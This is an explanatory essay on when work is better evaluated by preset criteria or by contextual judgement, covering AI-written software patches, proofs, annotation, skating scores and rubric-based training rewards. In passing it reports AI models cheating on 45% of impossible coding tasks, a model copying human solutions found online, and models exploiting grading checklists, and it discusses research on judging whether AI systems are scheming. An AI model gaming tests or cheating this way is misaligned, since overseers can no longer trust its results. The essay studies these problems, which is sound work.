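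Training is a more plausible explanation, because developers can use a proof checker to produce as much feedback as they like. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. If training is the cause, models should improve at choosing proposals once they have enough good examples. Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences in the instructions, which helped some models but not others. Models often drew crude lessons from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A few examples in the instructions are much weaker than training on thousands, so the experiment doesn't show whether training is the cause.

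How work is evaluated also affects what counts as success. A model that searches for proofs can fail many times without consequence, because a computer can discard the failed attempts, whereas each failure lowers an average score on Epoch's tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. If it makes 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt for the user. Without one, somebody has to read up to 20 attempts and recognise a good one, which makes the model far less useful. A model is therefore more capable in practice when its work is easy to check, even if checking plays no part in its training.

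The three results also involve different models, and the mathematics came from one that OpenAI had not released, so comparing the results cannot separate the explanations. Evaluating the same work in two ways would be more informative, for example by running tests on a program and asking its maintainers whether they would accept it.

Data from inside OpenAI suggest that how easily people can check a kind of work isn't enough to predict how often AI will do it successfully. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research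 infrastructure. Code is usually easier to test than a message to colleagues, yet the agents did better at communication. The messages may have been shorter tasks, or researchers may have accepted an adequate message but not code that almost works.

### Whether longer tasks need more judgement

Difficulty and contextual judgement might still go together in practice, because people usually leave more unspecified when they request a longer task. They can check a chart at a glance, but for a month-long study they rely on the researcher to make hundreds of choices that nobody mentioned, such as which result to put first and when to abandon an idea.

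A task can become much less likely to succeed as the number of unstated choices in it grows. Suppose each choice has a 97% chance of being acceptable to the client, and one unacceptable choice ruins the work. A task with 20 such choices would succeed about 54% of the time, and a task with 100 would succeed about 5% of the time. Real clients forgive many small faults, so the success rate would usually fall more slowly.

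METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

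Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the difference partly to automatic grading, which steers test designers towards clear-cut tasks. This is plausible because a designer who cannot say how to grade a task will probably leave it out. The time estimates may also contribute. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is too small to explain the whole gap, but people who already know OpenAI's systems may also finish a task much faster than outsiders. ErnestScribbler found that the rate at which horizons double hardly changed under different assumptions.

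METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving at hard-to-score work, so these results may not last long.

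A task's length is still separate from how much unstated judgement it requires. No hidden requirements affect whether a long formal proof is valid, because Lean checks every step against the same rules. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* lists short emails that AI couldn't answer without more context. One asks about a possible job, and the reply depends on whether the recipient is interested and when they are free. Another follows up on a conversation that the AI had no access to. A stranger would also have trouble judging the replies without that context.

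In ordinary work, longer tasks therefore tend to require more judgement, but evaluators can weaken this tendency. A client who divides a month-long study into weekly stages can state more of the requirements and correct misunderstandings before they spread. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not show that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours on work that nobody has specified.

### When neither mode is dependable

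For some tasks, nobody can write adequate criteria, and the people who judge the work make consistent mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Their main concern is a plan in which AI systems do most of the research needed to show that the next, more powerful AI is safe. That research would end in an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.

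Judging whether a system is scheming differs from judging a condolence note because the question has a factual answer. But researchers cannot put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system they care about. A checklist would only show that the system had passed the substitute tests.

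Expert judgement may not help either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Asking more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the mistake, because averaging verdicts does not remove a bias that the judges share.

Combining evidence from several studies can also create false confidence if the studies share an assumption. Suppose a system is scheming, and each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing this. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that an assumption they all share is false, in which case every study will miss it. The chance that all ten miss it is then just over 10%, roughly a hundred times higher. The overall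 conclusion can therefore be far too confident even if nobody made an error in any single study.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to read. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement of how often such errors occur, but today's models already show related behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

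They discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train models on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of completed experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But they could not easily confirm that it had, since that would mean evaluating the original task. Or they could divide a hard question into parts that people judge more reliably, perhaps by having two AI systems debate and asking a person to decide one crucial point. Some parts would still need judgement, and somebody would have to work out how closely errors in different parts are connected.

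Researchers can test these remedies on questions that people other than the evaluators can already answer. For example, they could ask people without medical training to assess difficult diagnoses with the help of an AI debate, then compare their verdicts with those of specialists. If the debate made the non-specialists more accurate, it might also help specialists with questions beyond their own ability. Nobody could confirm this directly, because no better-informed group could check the specialists' answers.

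## Cases that can be evaluated either way

Nobody can yet check a verdict on whether an AI system is scheming, but evaluators can judge much ordinary work by measurement or by contextual judgement, or use both and see where the verdicts differ. Software patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code, are a well-documented example. A computer can run tests on a patch, and a maintainer of the program can read it and decide whether to merge it into the program.

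### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. In March 2026, METR reported on a review of such patches by four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

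The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, models' scores from the maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

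The adjustment treats every rejected human patch as the result of noise, but some may have fallen short of standards that had risen since the projects merged them. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The unadjusted gap was about 35 points, so a different correction could change its size but would probably not remove it. The gap ranged from 18 points for the scikit-learn project to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's strictness may explain the difference more than the project does.

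The evidence that the gap was growing was weak. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this was not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that led the field when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. The models had a single attempt at each patch, whereas human contributors can usually read a maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers.

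METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The researchers estimated these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. A patch that fails review can therefore still save time, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record.

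### Turning objections into checks

The models in both studies came out in 2024 and 2025. Newer results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how maintainers of 36 projects turned their own requirements into criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. As in KWBench, a patch that fails any essential criterion, or "blocker", scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score.

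Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the latest version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. They suggest that recent models still often fall short of what maintainers want, at least on tasks Cognition designed to be difficult.

METR's maintainers rejected patches because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code or were badly written. More thorough tests could have caught many patches of the first two kinds, since those faults affect what the program does. Badly written code is harder to test for, but FrontierCode's methods show that a computer can check some of what maintainers mean by quality.

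| Objection to a patch | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The same bug remains in a similar part of the program | Run a test on that part too |
| The patch breaks the build or the formatting rules | Run the project's own build and formatting commands |
| Its new tests don't detect the bug | Run them on the unfixed program, where they should fail |
| It changes unrelated files | Compare the changed files with a permitted list |
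| The code is hard to read or ignores the project's habits | Give a model judge a written description of what to look for |
| The project doesn't want the feature | Ask the maintainers |

Someone still has to think of each check. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints every warning message. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text, so no test of the output would reveal the difference. But if a maintainer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The task's author foresaw this and made using the function for only part of a message a blocker. Anyone who can read the code can check this criterion, though it took experience to see that it mattered.

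Cognition emphasizes requirements that a programmer should be able to infer without being told. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program, a thorough programmer will look for the same bug in similar parts. A benchmark can leave such a requirement out of the model's instructions but include it in grading criteria set in advance. It can therefore test whether the model uses judgement while still evaluating the model's work by measurement.

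Each task's author looked for gaps in the criteria by pretending to be a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to pass with a bad patch. The author also wrote a good but unusual patch to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. A more direct test would have other maintainers of the same projects decide, without seeing the rubric scores, whether to merge new patches, and then compare their decisions with the scores.

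### What maintainers miss

Maintainers make mistakes that measurement would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 patches that coding agents had written and projects had merged to make their programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old version of the program. Such tests may confirm that a faster program still gives the right answers, but showing that it is faster requires timing both versions.

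Preparing FrontierCode 2.0 exposed other mistakes. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle problems. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people confirmed it.

Some faults in code appear only after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 merged patches from AI agents and reports that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. If 10% of human patches needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' patches would. When maintainers merged them, the patches that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others on the signals the researchers recorded, so it would have been hard to tell which ones deserved a closer look.

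A project's decision not to merge a patch is even weaker evidence of the patch's quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 unmerged patches written by agents. Nobody had properly reviewed 38% of them, and another 23% duplicated other work. Only 17% had failed a build or test, and 4% added features that the project didn't want. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of 353 rejections and no visible reason in 33.1%. METR paid its maintainers to review each patch and explain their decision, so their verdicts are better evidence of quality than ordinary merge records.

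Some of the reasons maintainers give are poor. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 patches that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. In 117 cases the maintainer's only reason was that the patch looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason in another 54. Using bots made this criterion quicker to apply but did not make it a better guide to quality.

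The best method depends on what the evaluation will be used to decide. A developer who compares 20 versions of a model every night needs tests, because maintainers could not read all the patches the models write. A project that is deciding whether to merge a patch needs someone to read it as well as tests, since somebody may have to maintain the code for years. If the patch is supposed to make the program faster, the project should also time the program.

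### Correct proofs and proofs that people understand

The two modes are easier to separate in mathematics. Lean can determine whether a formal proof is correct once people have confirmed that it states the right theorem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

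Mathematicians had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians found it unsatisfying. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. In 2005, Georges Gonthier verified a proof of the theorem with a proof checker, which settled whether it was correct but did not give them that understanding.

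Judging whether a proof aids understanding requires knowledge of the field. A mathematician might ask whether the proof shows why the theorem is true, and whether its method could solve other problems. The answers depend on what people already know, since a technique that is routine in geometry may be new in number theory. Evaluators could also measure some of the effects by giving one group of students the new proof and another group an older one, then seeing which group does better at proving a related theorem. They could count how many later papers use the method, but they might have to wait ten years for those papers to appear.

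Formal checking sometimes improves understanding too. In December 2020, Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for help verifying a theorem because he wanted to be certain of its difficult proof. Volunteers finished checking it in Lean about a year and a half later. While doing so, they found a way to simplify one part of the argument, and Scholze said he had learnt what made the proof work.

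People can go wrong by using a correct result as evidence for a larger claim. Jing (2026) calls this "standing substitution" in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine but the main argument merely repeats another scholar's, without dealing with evidence against it. The report would rightly pass a citation check, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an established interpretation of history for that reason. People make the same mistake if they take a SWE-bench score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software problems. Jing recommends recording what an evaluation examined and which conclusions it permits, so that later readers can see when someone claims more.

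An engineer who wants to use a theorem may only need to know that it is true, in which case checking the proof in Lean is enough. A journal choosing between two correct proofs, or a university choosing between two mathematicians, also has to judge what other people could learn from them.

### Labelling offensive speech

Two people can read the same joke and honestly disagree about whether it is offensive. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) advise anyone collecting labels for such judgements to decide in advance how to treat disagreement. Under their prescriptive approach, annotators apply one written guideline, and a disagreement suggests that someone made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear. Annotators following the descriptive approach record their own views, and disagreement is part of what the researchers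 want to know.

Röttger and colleagues tried both approaches on 200 tweets, with 20 annotators in each group. They measured how much annotators agreed about which tweets were hateful, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What annotators received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A request for their own views | 0.20 |
| An instruction to set their own views aside, with a short definition | 0.15 |
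| The same instruction, with a detailed guideline | 0.78 |

Asking people to be objective made no noticeable difference until the researchers also explained in detail what to look for. This supports using preset criteria when annotators need to agree, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right.

A company that removes posts under a published policy has good reason to use a guideline, because users expect it to treat similar posts alike. A researcher who wants to know whom a joke hurts would lose that information by enforcing one. Suppose 100 people rate a joke, and 15 of them belong to the group it mocks. All 15 find it offensive, and so do ten of the other 85. A majority vote would label the joke harmless, because only 25% of the raters object, and the label would hide the difference between the two groups. The company may still allow the joke, but it can make a better decision if it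 knows about that difference.

Raskin and colleagues used both approaches in their study of slop. For factual questions, such as who had closed a patch, they measured how closely their own answers agreed, and every figure was at least 0.90. When they interpreted maintainers' reasons, they did not report agreement because they considered their differences informative. They discussed these differences and settled on a shared set of categories.

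The descriptive approach differs slightly from contextual judgement, because someone who reports being offended needn't claim that other people ought to be. A moderator who allows a slur because members of the group it targets are using it affectionately among themselves does claim that colleagues ought to agree. Even a company with a detailed guideline needs moderators to make such judgements about posts that the guideline's writers didn't foresee.

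### Figure skating after 2002

Figure skating judges used to give each performance two marks out of 6.0, one for technical merit and one for presentation. The marks served mainly to rank the skaters, so a judge who gave an early skater 5.9 left little room for anyone better. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five of the nine judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair whose performance many spectators preferred. The French judge reported being pressured to vote for the Russians, but later withdrew the statement. The Canadians also received gold medals, and in 2004 the International Skating Union adopted a new scoring system.

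Under the new system, officials score each jump, spin and step sequence separately, starting from a published base value. A technical panel uses video replays to confirm what the skater did, and the judges then raise or lower the value according to how well the skater did it. Under values introduced in 2018, for example, a quadruple toe loop was worth 9.5 points and a triple 4.2. A skater who completed the rotations of a quadruple but fell on landing lost half its value and another point, leaving 3.75, slightly less than the score for a competent triple. Judges also mark broader qualities such as composition, so the system still includes some of the judgement that the old one required.

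The new figure skating scoring system gives skaters a record of where they won and lost points. A coach can see that one jump was short of a full rotation, and can compare this month's performance with last month's even if the other competitors have changed. Under the old system, a coach who saw a 5.7 for technical merit had little idea what to work on.

It is less clear that the reform made judges fairer. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that skaters' advantage from having a judge from their own country increased slightly after the reforms. This shows that scoring more items was not enough to prevent favouritism, since a biased judge can add a little to many separate scores. It doesn't show that itemised scoring increased favouritism, because the union had also begun to hide which judge gave which mark, which made bias harder for outsiders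 to detect.

Skaters also learnt to plan their programmes around the points. Jumps in the second half earned a 10% bonus because they are harder for a tired skater. At the 2018 Olympics, Alina Zagitova put every jump of the longer programme in the second half and won the gold medal. This took exceptional stamina, which the bonus rewarded, but critics thought the programme lopsided. The union then limited the bonus in that programme to the last three jumps or combinations.

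Itemised scoring suits a skating competition because skaters deserve to know why they lost. The producer of an ice show has no duty to explain the choice to the skaters who audition, and might do better to watch them perform and choose the one who holds an audience's attention.

### What it costs to decide in advance

Legal scholars have studied when it is worth writing detailed criteria before any cases arise. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard, a different meaning of "standard" from Sadler's.

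To set a speed limit, lawmakers have to work out what speed is safe. If they ban excessive speed instead, a court has to work this out in each case, and drivers have to guess what the court will decide. A speed limit therefore takes more work to write but less to apply and follow. Writing a detailed rule is worthwhile when many similar cases will arise, because lawmakers do the work once for all of them, but most of that work is wasted on a situation that may never recur.

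Kaplow also points out that a rule need not be simple. A speed limit of 55 may be too high in fog and too low on an empty road at noon, but lawmakers can set different limits for different conditions. A court that applies a vague standard might also overlook the fog. When preset criteria produce a bad result, evaluators can therefore consider writing better ones before relying on judgement.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of when a rubric saves time. Suppose the rubric takes 40 hours to write and cuts the time needed to grade each item from 30 minutes to 3. It saves 27 minutes an item, and 40 hours is 2,400 minutes, so the number of items needed to recover the cost is:

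2,400 ÷ (30 − 3) ≈ 88.9

The rubric starts to save time overall at the 89th item, if it leads to no more mistakes than the slower method. That point comes later if the work keeps changing. If the author has to spend another eight hours revising the rubric for every 50 items, this adds 9.6 minutes per item, and the rubric doesn't save time overall until about the 138th item.

Benchmarks can reach these numbers quickly. In the first version of FrontierCode, each model attempted every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, so 18 combinations of model and effort would produce 90 attempts at a task. A software project that receives a particular patch once could not justify spending 40 hours writing criteria for it. The project can still write criteria that apply to every patch, such as a template for describing the change. In the patches Raskin and colleagues studied, breaking contribution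 guidelines was the reason bots gave most often.

### What decides a borderline case

Suppose a housing association sends 300 letters a year to tenants who have to move out during repairs. If a checklist took 40 hours to write and the other times were the same, it would save 135 hours of grading a year, or 95 hours in the first year after subtracting the writing time. The association would then have to ask how much harm the checklist's mistakes might do.

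Suppose that in three letters a year the checklist misses a serious fault that a housing adviser would have noticed. The checklist saves 95 hours in the first year, or about 32 hours for each missed fault. It is still worth using if the fault is a cold tone that takes an hour to apologise for, but the harm from a letter that tells burglars which flats are empty could easily exceed 32 hours' work. The association might therefore have the adviser read only letters that mention more than one flat. If there were 30 of these, reading them would take 15 hours, and the association would still save 80 hours in the first year.

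When an error would be serious, the better method is whichever is more likely to catch it, and that isn't always judgement. An adviser may be better at noticing a list of empty flats, but a program is less likely to miss a wrong date in the 200th letter. Similarly, software maintainers approved patches that would have failed a timing test.

Appeals matter more when a verdict affects somebody's income or reputation. Only 4.1% of the contributors in the study by Raskin and colleagues protested when a maintainer labelled or closed their patch, perhaps because most had little to lose. A drafter whose bonus depended on the association's verdicts would care much more. An adviser could give written reasons for each verdict, but the drafter would still have to guess what the adviser would want next time.

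The same bonus would give drafters a reason to exploit the checklist, for instance by adding "We are here to help" to every letter. The risk is greater with AI models because they can make thousands of attempts during training and may find exploits that the designers overlooked. In METR's earlier study, Claude sometimes found the original human solution online, and METR discarded those runs. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, partly to prevent models from training on them, but an employer can hardly hide the criteria for a bonus from its staff. The employer could publish the checklist and have an adviser read a random sample of letters, so that drafters gain less by satisfying the checklist's wording alone. Advisers can be fooled too, especially by a drafter who has learnt what a particular adviser likes.

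More careful measurement can't settle a disagreement about what people want. Some software projects refuse all AI-written code, some refuse it only from first-time contributors, and others accept it if a person writes the description. Each project can enforce its own policy with a checklist, but no single criterion would suit all of them. Similarly, some tenants may prefer a warm letter and others may want only the dates. The association could use one style consistently or ask each tenant which they prefer.

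## Methods that draw criteria out of judgements

A housing association can also ask its advisers to judge letters first, and then turn their verdicts into a scale or a list of criteria that other people can use. The advisers still decide what matters, but someone else may be able to repeat the result. In the simplest method of this kind, advisers only say which of two letters is better.

### Comparative judgement

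In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. He assumed that a person's impression of a crime varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. People asked which of two crimes is worse will then split evenly if the crimes are about equally serious, but nearly all will pick the same one if it is far more serious. The size of the majority therefore indicates how far apart the crimes are, without anyone having to score either of them.

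Researchers now often use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each piece of work a strength, s, and calculates the chance that one beats another:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose advisers prefer letter B to letter A in 30 of 40 comparisons. B is three times as strong as A, because 30/40 = 3/(3 + 1). If they prefer A to letter C in 32 of 40 comparisons, A is four times as strong as C. That makes B 12 times as strong as C, so B should beat C about 92% of the time (12/13), even though nobody has compared the two. The landlord's weighted sum gave B and C the same total because it had no criterion for C's list of empty flats. Advisers who compare whole letters can take the list into account without one.

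With more letters, a computer calculates the strengths that best fit all the results. A hundred letters form 4,950 pairs, but the advisers need to judge only a small fraction of them. In 2019 San Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 assessments of this kind and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work. Because each comparison covers two letters, a hundred letters would need at most 700. A reliability of 0.90 takes 26 to 37 comparisons per piece. In 2012 Alastair Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.96 for writing by primary-school children. His system saved effort by pairing pieces that seemed close in quality, but Tom Bramley later used simulations to show that this kind of pairing inflates the reliability figure.

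Comparing letters removes one source of noise, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can pick the same winner. But it leaves out the reasons for each choice, so a drafter learns that a letter ranked 31st without learning why. A ranking also does not show whether any letter is good enough to send. To find out, the association could include old letters that it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable, and see where they rank.

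A single scale can also hide disagreement. Suppose one adviser ranks the letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The formula gives all three letters equal strength, just as it would if the advisers had no preference.

### Agreement about creativity

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, a method for judging creativity. Amabile treated a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In one typical use, children make collages from the same materials and artists rate them, using their own understanding of "creative". The artists work separately, see the collages in different random orders, and compare them with one another instead of with an ideal. They also rate qualities such as technical skill,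 so researchers can check whether the artists are merely calling neat collages creative.

Researchers then calculate how well the judges agree. The average of several judges can be reliable even if individual judges often differ. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of only 0.3, the estimated reliability of an average over ten judges is:

(10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81

A high figure for a panel therefore doesn't mean that one of its members could do the job alone. Who is on the panel also matters. In 2008 James Kaufman and colleagues compared ten experts' ratings of 205 poems with those of 106 non-experts, who agreed poorly with each other and with the experts.

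The technique lets judges respond to anything they notice, including qualities they could not name. But because the judges' agreement defines a product as creative, they cannot all be wrong. If every artist on the panel dislikes an unfamiliar style, even a brilliant collage in that style is uncreative by definition. Judges also compare works only with others within a study, so a rating of 6 in one study may mean something different from a 6 in another.

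### Checklists from workshops

Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study of cultural images noticed faults that no one had listed in advance. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues turned discussions of this kind into checklists. They held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered two objects from its own culture, such as a guide cane, a mridangam drum or a Kasavu saree.

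The participants looked at photographs and AI-generated images, or listened to descriptions of them, and said whether each could represent the object to the public. They then listed what mattered most. The researchers turned their answers into five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image had to meet them all. Many criteria came from knowing how people use the object. For example, the drum needs leather straps along its body because players use them to tune it. A rubric that GPT-4o wrote for comparison required a braille notetaker to have a visual display, which does not help a blind person.

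The researchers left out criteria that participants disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This made the checklists easier to apply but removed the disagreement from the results. Participants had disagreed with one another about 33% of the images, but applying a checklist produces a single result for each.

When a researcher applied the checklists to the workshop images, the verdicts matched the majority view more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence because the criteria came from discussing the same images. The checklists did find faults in 300 new images, including some from models the participants had not seen, but no new participants judged those images, so nobody knows what the checklists missed.

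Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to apply the checklists to the new images. It agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researchers at least as often on five of the six objects. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a current model might do better, but its agreement would also need to be compared with that of a judge that rejects every image.

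### Revising the answers

Sometimes the mistake is in the reference answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in long AI-written research reports about their own fields. Hidden among the claims were some whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Huang and colleagues therefore let AI systems challenge the specialists' labels, in a procedure they call "audit-then-score":

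1. Experts label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and record their reasons.
2. An AI system checks the same claims. If it disagrees with a label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the system's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the system against the revised labels.

After three rounds in which the experts acted as auditors and the AI systems became more capable, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The experts resisted a wrong suggestion from the AI on 13.3% of the hidden claims and were misled on 2.8%, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The three rounds took about a third of the total expert time, because there was less to dispute in each round. But 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained a planted error, so the improvement was mostly in catching planted errors, and it may be smaller for ordinary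 claims.

Audit-then-score suits questions that evidence can settle. If advisers have marked a letter as free of errors and a challenger points out that 14 June is a Sunday, the advisers should change the mark. But a persuasive system might win an argument about whether the letter's tone is acceptable without being right. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

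### Rubrics as training rewards

AI developers also use criteria to train models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions that have no simple answer key. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and a model judge scored them against the criteria.

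In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding common pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one gets a reward of (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65.

In another version, the judge grades holistically but is guided by a rubric, reading the whole list of criteria and giving a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One general rubric for every question worked less well because it missed what particular questions required.

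Gunjal and colleagues also compared several rewards on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

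A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. The criteria in this scheme are still fixed in advance, because whoever writes them has not seen the answers that the model being trained will give.

### Criteria for particular answers

Several research groups have tried writing criteria after looking at answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers when given different rubrics. They used JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, which contains votes from Chatbot Arena.

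| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Written after reading the answers, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the question alone was worse than none. Rubrics written after reading answers did better on both tests, but on PPE only the refined ones beat having no rubric. To refine a rubric, a language model splits any criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet, because such a criterion does too little to distinguish the answers. It also removes duplicates and criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. That last step assumes the stronger model is usually right. The results are good evidence for emergent criteria when GPT-4o writes the rubric, but a person who knew the subject might write a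 much better rubric from the question alone.

Shen and colleagues then used the refined rubrics in training. Rewards rose by up to 160% for one small model and 60% for another, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Higher rewards don't prove that the answers improved, because training directly optimizes the reward. But both models also did better on two outside tests.

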